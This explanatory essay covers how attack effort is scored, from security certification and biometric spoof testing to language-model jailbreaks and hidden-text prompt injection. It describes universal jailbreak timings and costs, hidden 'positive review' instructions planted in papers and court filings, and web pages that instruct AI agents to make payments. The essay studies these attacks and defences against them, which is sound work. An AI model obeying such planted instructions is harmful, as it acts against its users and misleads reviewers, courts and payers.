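The basic calculation of attack potential doesn't include how often an attack works, so an attack that works once in fifty attempts gets the same points as one that works every time. Evaluators may take luck into account when they justify a different rating. Biometric testing needs the success rate, because a printed photo might fool a camera on one attempt and fail on the next.

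Several standards therefore combine the two. ISO (2020) extends the Common Criteria to presentation attack detection, which means spotting a photo, mask or other fake held up to a sensor. ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the general standard for testing such systems. A list of biometric testing terms at nlfnorm.cz includes an "accept rate at the given attack potential", the share of fakes the system accepts among attacks that need a given amount of effort.

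The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, certifies fingerprint and face readers used for logging in without a password. Its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) sorts fakes into levels by attack potential, with the easiest at Level A and harder ones at Level B. Laboratories test several kinds of fake at each level, and the number of kinds at Level B rose from six to eight in 2021, according to the revision history in the Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2023). iBeta's *Biometrics ISO PAD and FIDO Comparison* (2022) explains that the test covers the full system, so a fake succeeds only if it also matches the person it imitates.

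The same history mentions two older limits on the share of fakes a system could accept, 15% for one certificate and 7% for a stricter one. FIDO has since replaced the first with a new set of levels. In Cao and colleagues' coloured-light tests, one of the two commercial systems accepted 10.6% of photos and would have met only the looser limit, while the other accepted 3.2% and would have met both. The comparison is rough because a certification laboratory follows a fixed procedure with several kinds of fake. Even a system that meets the stricter limit is safe only if it also restricts retries.

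FIDO also updates its lists as attackers' tools improve. It added deepfake videos to the tests at Levels A and B in August 2023, according to FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). But a test that holds fakes up to a camera would not necessarily have caught the Shanghai tax fraudsters, because they fed their videos directly into the phone.

### Feasibility ratings for cars

Like the Common Criteria, the vehicle security standard ISO/SAE 21434 rates attacks by effort, but its labels run in the opposite direction. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists four ratings for how feasible an attack is, from "high" for low effort to "very low" for very high effort. An attack anybody could carry out has "high" feasibility under the vehicle standard but needs only "basic" attack potential under the Common Criteria.

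The software company itemis gives the reasoning in its glossary entry *Attack Feasibility*. Engineers can estimate how often a part will fail by chance, but attackers look for the path that takes the least effort. Gilmer and colleagues' objection to the stop-sign stickers is similar, since covering the sign with a bag takes less effort. Attackers may not know the easiest path, but assuming they do is a sensible starting point for a defender.

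The standard also includes a separate rating of the attack's impact, which the three survey-based measures lack. However, Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025) point out that the standard doesn't specify exactly how to determine either the feasibility or the impact rating. It recommends three methods for feasibility, including one that adapts the Common Criteria points and another that borrows from a general scoring system for software flaws. Two companies could therefore follow the standard properly and still rate the same attack differently.

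### Scoring a lamp and a pixel attack

Suppose that a bank's app checks customers' selfies, and a criminal has a photo of one customer. The criminal could print the photo and use AdvColor's lamp, or change the photo's pixels slightly and feed the file to the app. The physical version of AdvColor took 24,315 queries, so the pixel attack in this example takes 25,000, which is within Cao and colleagues' usual range. The remaining assumptions are invented:

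- The attacker searches on a public copy of the model at one query per second. Either search takes about seven hours, and writing the software brings the total to between a day and a week (1 point).
- The attacker writes the search software and counts as an expert (6 points).
- Everything the attacker needs to know about the bank's system is public (0 points).
- The finished attack takes one short session with the app, which counts as easy access (1 point).
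- The lamp, tripod and printer are standard equipment (0 points). The pixel attack needs a tool that replaces the camera's picture with a file, which counts as specialised (4 points).

The lamp attack scores 8 points and the pixel attack scores 12. Expertise accounts for at least half of each total, and equipment accounts for the entire 4-point difference between them. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time.

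| Changed assumption | Lamp | Pixel attack | Easier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | Lamp |
| The app lets users upload a picture file | 8 | 8 | Neither |
| Both searches must use the live app, with 100 accounts and five tries a day on each | 23 | 27 | Lamp |
| Somebody publishes a colour that works | 1 | 12 | Lamp |
| Somebody sells a complete pixel-attack kit with instructions | 8 | 5 | Pixel attack |

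Restricting queries changes the totals most. At 500 tries a day, either search takes about seven weeks, which raises the score for elapsed time to 7 points and the score for window of opportunity to 10. The restriction affects both attacks equally, so the lamp attack is still easier.

Only the last change reverses the ranking. A layman who buys a kit can finish within a day, while the lamp attack still needs an expert to find the colour. Such a kit is plausible, because the black-market kits that Wang described already combined camera software with tutorials. The ranking of the two attacks therefore depends more on whether somebody sells one of them as a kit than on the techniques they use.

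The score also omits scalability. The lamp's user can keep the same colour for every victim, but the other attacker would need a new search for each one, which would take 29 days for a hundred victims. Scoring that whole campaign as one attack would raise elapsed time from 1 point to 7. The method doesn't call for this, because a certificate is about whether a product can be broken at all.

### Adding up rankings

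Each factor is only a ranking. An expert knows more than a proficient person, but nobody has measured how much more, or how that compares with an extra month of work. Adding the points assumes that the factors can be put on a common scale. In the Common Criteria table, needing an expert instead of a layman adds 6 points, slightly less than the 7 for an attack that takes two months. According to the method itself, these values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies.

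A different exchange rate could produce a different ranking. If specialised equipment were worth 8 points, and both kinds of bespoke equipment were raised to keep the same order, the pixel kit would score 9 instead of 5. The lamp attack, at 8, would then be the easier one again, even though neither attack had changed. For the same reason, a 12-point attack isn't 50% harder than an 8-point one.

Small disagreements between evaluators can also have large effects. One evaluator might rate the attacker in the original example as an expert, while another might rate the attacker as only proficient because the attack combines published techniques. The lower rating would reduce the pixel attack's score from 12 to 9. A product vulnerable to the attack could still get a level 2 certificate if the score were 12, but it would fail at every level if the score were 9.

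The factors also overlap. Under the method, skill or equipment can substitute for time, and evaluators should consider whichever combination is easier for the attacker. A further problem is that a product may have several weaknesses that each look hard to exploit until an attacker uses one to make another easier.

Motivation isn't one of the five factors either. According to the Common Criteria method, it is hard to derive the probability of an attack from the attacker's motivation, except in extreme cases. That is fair, but it means a score cannot replace an estimate of who would attack and what they would gain.

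Still, the five separate ratings are useful even when their total isn't. They show that equipment and packaging determine how the lamp compares with the pixel attack, which an invisibility limit would not have revealed. When an evaluator publishes all five, others can see which one they dispute.

### Expert hours for language models

Researchers have begun to measure language models' safeguards by the effort needed to get around them, though these models have no five-factor score. Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate software that blocks dangerous answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets around these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests.

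The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these safeguards by having experts attack them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests on the first model and just over 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so recording only success or failure would have shown no difference between the two models.

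The Common Criteria scale gives 0 points for elapsed time to any attack that takes less than a day, so a 10-minute attack and a 7-hour attack score the same. Even with 6 points for an expert and 1 for easy access, the 7-hour attack would total 7, and a product vulnerable to it would fail at every level. Certification scales need categories for attacks that take months, but progress in language-model safeguards has so far been almost entirely within the less-than-a-day category.

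The time a jailbreak takes varies widely with what the attacker asks for. According to the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Safeguards also differ between companies. General ability explains little of the difference, since AISI found almost no correlation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack ($R^2 = 0.097$).

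The Decoder reports that in a later test, on cyberattacks, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This time is not directly comparable with the earlier seven hours, because the requests were different. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

The 40-fold difference is also uncertain because each time comes from a single search, and an expert might get lucky early or spend hours on a bad idea. If search times vary as widely as the waiting times between random events, these two results would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to about 1,600. The kinds of attack are better evidence of real progress, because the quick one used a weakness that was already public, while the slow one required the expert to develop something new.

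An insider's hours don't translate directly into an outsider's either. OpenAI says it gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of its internal monitoring models. An attacker without that help would probably need longer. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, but gives no figure. The measure also depends on companies' cooperation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI didn't get to test one model before its release.

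### The same effort in dollars

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, measures effort in money instead. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known attack techniques, ran several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak this way. It defined a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

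| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | \$58 for all fields, \$24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under \$300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over \$14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over \$14,000 |

Using the same toolkit on every model makes the comparison fairer than having a different expert spend an afternoon on each. Attackers can also switch models. If Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally useful for some crime, raising the cost of jailbreaking GPT-5.6 Sol from \$14,000 to \$50,000 would protect nobody, because the attacker could jailbreak Grok 4.5 for \$58 instead.

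The prices assume an unskilled attacker who relies on the toolkit. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, and the researchers held back some attacks. They describe the prices as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it. The trade-off between skill and money is also visible in the separate Common Criteria factors but not in a price.

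### From hours to estimated risk

A developer still has to decide whether seven hours is enough. In May 2025, UK AISI posted about an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who measures the effort needed to evade the safeguards and uses that figure to estimate how many would-be attackers the safeguards would deter. The developer can then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

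A simplified model shows how effort turns into risk:

$$R = N \times S(T) \times p \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of people a year who would try to misuse the model, and $S(T)$ is the share of them who would keep trying for the $T$ hours that a jailbreak takes. The model's help raises each person's chance of causing the harm by $p$, and $h$ is the size of the harm. Safeguards mainly affect $S(T)$.

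The next table applies this to AISI's two times. It assumes that every attacker needs as long as AISI's expert did, and that attackers give up at a steady rate, with half of those remaining dropping out in each period. The lengths of these periods are invented.

| Time for half to give up | Still trying after 10 minutes | Still trying after 7 hours | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 0.8% | 114 times |
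| 5 hours | 98% | 38% | 2.6 times |
| 50 hours | 99.8% | 91% | 1.1 times |

The same increase in effort could cut the risk by a factor of a hundred or hardly at all, depending on how persistent attackers are. Seven hours is a strong barrier if most misuse comes from bored or impulsive people, but it would barely hinder a determined group planning an attack over several months. Judging which row is closest to the truth requires evidence about attackers' persistence, which is much harder to get than a record of a red team's hours. Counting expert hours more precisely wouldn't replace that evidence.

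The values of $p$ and $h$ are at least as uncertain, especially for disasters that have never happened. Writing the argument down lets critics challenge each number. A developer who claims that a model is safe because it withstood seven hours of attack is implicitly assuming the values in one row of the table.

### When somebody shares the method

All of these scores depend on how much of the work somebody else has already done. The Common Criteria method notes that people sometimes create attack tools that take little expertise to use and distribute them free on the internet. It also assumes that evaluators who find a weakness will write step-by-step instructions for exploiting it on another copy of the product. The first attacker needs the time and skill to find the weakness and work out how to exploit it, while anyone who gets the instructions needs only enough to follow them.

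If one expert spends 7 hours finding a jailbreak and a thousand people use it, the search time averages about 25 seconds per person. In the worked example, publishing a colour cut the lamp attack's score from 8 points to 1. AISI's 10-minute result may show how quickly a safeguard can be broken once an attack on it has been published, since the expert only had to find and apply a known weakness. FAR.AI found that the components of some successful jailbreaks were on public forums and in code repositories, where a person could locate them in about fifteen minutes.

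Automation can also reduce the expertise an attack requires, even if nobody shares a particular jailbreak. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Someone with such a tool might need far less expertise than AISI's testers needed in 2025.

A score therefore needs a date, and somebody has to revise it. The Common Criteria method requires this in one situation. Evaluators assessing a product built from certified parts can normally skip weaknesses that were public at the time of the earlier evaluation, but they must reassess any that new technology has made much easier to exploit.

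Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with four factors: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to obtain. A public jailbreak gets the maximum score on the last factor, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets zero. Ease of use counts only the work left for someone who already has the instructions. The scale therefore separates the effort of obtaining a jailbreak from the effort of using it, which a single count of hours would combine.

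A jailbreak's rating on Anthropic's scale can also fall over time. In a hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds the software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could. The same result today would get the lowest rating, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. An effort score would not reflect this change, because it measures how hard the safeguards are to beat, not whether beating them gives an attacker anything useful.

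The draft has some of the old weaknesses. It adds up four rankings, so the number of points assigned to each rank could again decide which of two jailbreaks scores higher. A high mark on one ranking can make up for a low mark on another, except that a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities always goes in the lowest category. Anthropic would also be rating failures of its own products, although its rules allow it to raise the calculated level but not to lower it.

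Developers can raise the required effort again after a jailbreak becomes known. OpenAI says it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure they no longer worked. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a known jailbreak at any time, and everyone who relied on it then has to find another.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off its monitoring, and that the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded. The effort needed to attack those copies can therefore only fall.

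## Hidden text aimed at language models

White text on a white page can be enough to steer a language model, because the model may receive words that no person sees. In this kind of attack, which researchers call indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in a document or web page and waits for someone to give it to a model, which may follow the instruction as if it came from the user. Changing the colour of a sentence takes a few seconds, whereas the jailbreaks that AISI timed took its experts up to seven hours. Hidden-text attacks are the best argument for keeping visibility as a measure of threat, because a person who noticed the text would often stop the attack.

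### One file, two versions

A PDF or web page stores its characters along with formatting such as colour, size and position. People see the formatted page, but many AI tools use a text extractor, which collects the characters and discards the formatting. White text on a white page is therefore invisible to people but reaches the model like any other text. The model receives the user's request and the document as one run of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions in the document.

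*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) put a sentence into a research paper in black, white and tiny type, and checked which tools picked it up.

| Tool | Black | White | Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT website | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini website | Yes | No | No |
| PyMuPDF, a text extractor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral OCR, given the PDF | Yes | Yes | Yes |
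| Mistral OCR, given a picture of the page | Yes | No | No |

Optical character recognition (OCR) extracts words from an image of a page, so it cannot detect white text on a white background. Keuper suspects that Gemini's website was also processing pages as images, though Google could change that at any time.

Web pages have the same weakness. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) made a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, five hidden in different ways and one in plain view. Text extractors dropped two of the hidden instructions, but the other three reached the model as ordinary text, along with the visible one. People saw that the service cost £52, while the model also received a request to say it was free.

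An Lp norm is no use here. If it compares pictures of the page before and after, white text on white changes no pixels, so

$$\|\delta\|_p = 0$$

which is also the score of an untouched page. If it counts changes to the extracted text, a white sentence scores the same as one in large black letters. Comparing pictures misses the attack, and comparing text misses the concealment.

Attackers can also hide an instruction behind text that people can read. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used an altered font that showed readers a harmless copyright notice where the file stored an instruction. The notice is visible but non-suspicious, and a search for white letters wouldn't find the instruction.

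### Hidden requests in research papers

Conferences ask other researchers to review each paper and recommend whether to accept it. Many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, but some reviewers do anyway. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) found hidden requests for good reviews in 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before review. The papers, mostly in computer science, had lead authors from 14 institutions in eight countries.

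Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched arXiv for phrases such as "give a positive review" and found 18 papers. Similar searches of four other preprint sites found none. The count is a minimum, because a keyword search misses unfamiliar wording and authors could hide text in the version they send to reviewers, then remove it before posting the paper publicly.

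Seven of the papers used exactly the same text, and most of the others used close variants or another shared template. Lin takes this as a sign that researchers copied from one another, which would mean that most of them didn't have to write the attack themselves.

Nikkei Asia quotes a professor at Waseda University in Japan who defended the text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. A co-author of another paper, at KAIST in South Korea, called it inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from a conference. Lin doubts the Waseda professor's explanation, because someone honestly setting a trap could have told the AI to review a completely different paper. All 18 papers contained instructions that would help their authors.

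### Whether the requests worked

The hidden requests may have had little effect on GPT-4o. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested one of them on two papers that a conference had rejected. The papers' average scores were 8.3 and 8 out of 10 without the hidden text, and 8.7 and 8 with it. A larger test of five wordings from the preprints also found no measurable effect, although instructions that the researchers designed themselves did raise scores. Both tests used the same two papers, and scores that were already about 8 out of 10 left little room for an increase.

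In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had five models review each of 100 papers three times. The table combines Lin's counts with the average scores from three of those models.

| Hidden request | Papers in Lin's search | DeepSeek | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.06 | 7.03 | 5.73 |
| Write a positive review | 10 | 7.73 | 6.92 | 5.78 |
| Recommend acceptance | 3 | 7.99 | 7.07 | 6.55 |
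| Both of these | 2 | 9.86 | 8.94 | 5.93 |
| Follow a detailed outline of a favourable review | 3 | 8.45 | 7.71 | 6.97 |

The most common request barely changed the scores Gemini and GPT-5 gave. Asking for both a positive review and acceptance raised DeepSeek's scores almost to the maximum, but only two papers did this, and the same text hardly affected GPT-5's scores. An author who didn't know which model a reviewer would use therefore couldn't predict whether the hidden text would work.

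More effort made the attack work better on some models. Zhou and colleagues had a model rewrite the hidden text up to three times, using feedback from a simulated reviewer. Average scores for DeepSeek and Gemini rose to at least 9.75, while those for GPT-5 stayed just below 7.

Keuper tested a plain sentence that praised the paper and asked for high scores. GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 54% of papers without it and 100% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro already accepted 94% without it and could rise only to 100%, so a sentence asking for low scores was a better test of how far the text could control it. That sentence cut Gemini's acceptances to zero. Three other models hardly reacted, but they also kept giving scores that the review form didn't allow, so they may have been bad at following instructions.

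The gap between models persists in newer ones. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 898 papers, looking at the papers to which each model had originally given less than 8. With Gemini 3 Flash, the hidden instruction lifted between 63% and 69% of these to 8 or more, depending on the conference and year. With GPT-5.4, it lifted between 0.3% and 4.9%. (Li and colleagues also give an overall figure of 71% for Gemini, which can't be an average of the three results because it is higher than all of them.)

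### Conferences that hide text themselves

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared in 2025 that hiding text to get a favourable review was misconduct, even though its reviewers weren't allowed to use AI. Its statement, quoted by Willison (2025), compares the practice to bribing a reviewer who isn't supposed to take bribes. The statement allows hidden text that only detects AI use.

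ICML then tried this on its own reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain that the organisers hid an instruction in every submission, telling any model to include two particular phrases in its review. They picked each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which gives

$$\binom{170{,}000}{2} \approx 14 \text{ billion}$$

possible pairs, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use the right pair by accident. The organisers caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of them.

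This is good evidence that hidden text can steer models in real use as well as in experiments. But adding a phrase is a much smaller change than reversing a verdict, and the organisers did not test whether hidden text could change scores. They also acknowledge that the method mostly catches people who paste in a model's answer unedited.

NeurIPS, another large conference, hid similar text in its 2026 submissions, and some reviewers saw it. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the computer scientist Sören Auer converted the papers he was reviewing to Word documents, which made the instructions visible. He assumed the first paper's authors had added them and initially rejected it. He withdrew his objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading other reviewers' discussions.

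### What an author gains by hiding the text

Auer's reaction explains why a dishonest author would hide an instruction. A reviewer who pastes the paper into a chatbot may never read the paper, but it has other reviewers. If each of $n$ readers has a chance $r$ of noticing the instruction, the chance that at least one of them does is $d = 1-(1-r)^n$, the same formula as for repeated attacks on a classifier.

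Suppose a paper has four reviewers, and each has a 50% chance of noticing an instruction in black type. The chance that at least one notices it is 94%. If white type reduces each reviewer's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one notices falls to about 4%.

Let $b$ be the chance that the instruction gets the paper accepted, $G$ the value of acceptance to the author, and $L$ the author's loss if somebody finds the text. The attack is worthwhile, roughly, if

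$$bG > dL$$

If the chance of success is 10% and the penalty equals the gain, $G$, only white text is worthwhile. If the penalty were five times the gain, white text wouldn't be worthwhile either, because the expected loss would be 20% of $G$ and the expected gain only 10%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how penalties can deter an attack that is free to carry out.

Visibility therefore counts towards the attack cost here, as it does for a fraudster who fears an investigator. Hidden text also needs no equipment and little skill, and the same sentence can work in many papers. A ranking by cost and scalability alone would put it near the top, so the case gives no reason to prefer visibility to those measures. But a ranking that left out visibility would not explain why attackers use white type.

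Hidden text can be found. In a 2026 Connecticut lawsuit, a plaintiff hid instructions in his filings telling any AI model to side with him. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* reports that a court worker noticed odd gaps in the documents. According to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*, the text had no effect because the state's courts don't use AI to review filings and the judge had read a printed copy. The judge still revoked the plaintiff's right to file documents electronically.

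Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes another case, in which a Brazilian court that did use AI tools found white text aimed at them and fined the two lawyers responsible. Both cases are known because someone found the text, so they can't show how often such text goes unnoticed.

### Documents that nobody reads

If no person opens the document, $n$ and $d$ are both zero, whatever colour the text is. This can happen with an AI agent, a model that browses websites and takes actions such as sending e-mails or making payments, because its user may never see the pages it visits. Saxton's visible note reached the model just as the white text did, so an attacker who expected only agents to read the page would gain little by hiding the text.

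Real attackers often have to account for human visitors too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake software documentation page that the security company Zscaler found in 2026. The page contained hidden instructions for agents to pay \$3 for a licence key. Zscaler tested an agent on the page in a closed environment, using 26 different models, and four made the payment.

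The harm outside the laboratory is less clear. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested, so there is no confirmed victim. The page also openly asked human visitors for money, and the attacker hid only the instructions to agents.

The possible harm depends on what the agent can do. The security company Forcepoint, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), considers an assistant low-risk if it only summarises pages, but a much more attractive target if it can make payments. The same article reports that Google found 32% more malicious instructions in its scans of public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025. This increase doesn't measure how common such instructions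 are. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

One defence is to give people and models the same content. Lin suggests comparing the text extracted from a file with the text OCR recognises in an image of it. A tool could also read only the image, although Collu and colleagues point out that OCR makes mistakes. Either method would push attackers towards visible instructions. That is a serious obstacle when a paper has four reviewers, but an agent browsing alone can follow visible instructions as easily as hidden ones.

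An agent's user could instead insist on approving every payment, but they would see the request for money and not the page that prompted it. Zscaler suspects that the attackers chose small amounts to avoid making users suspicious.
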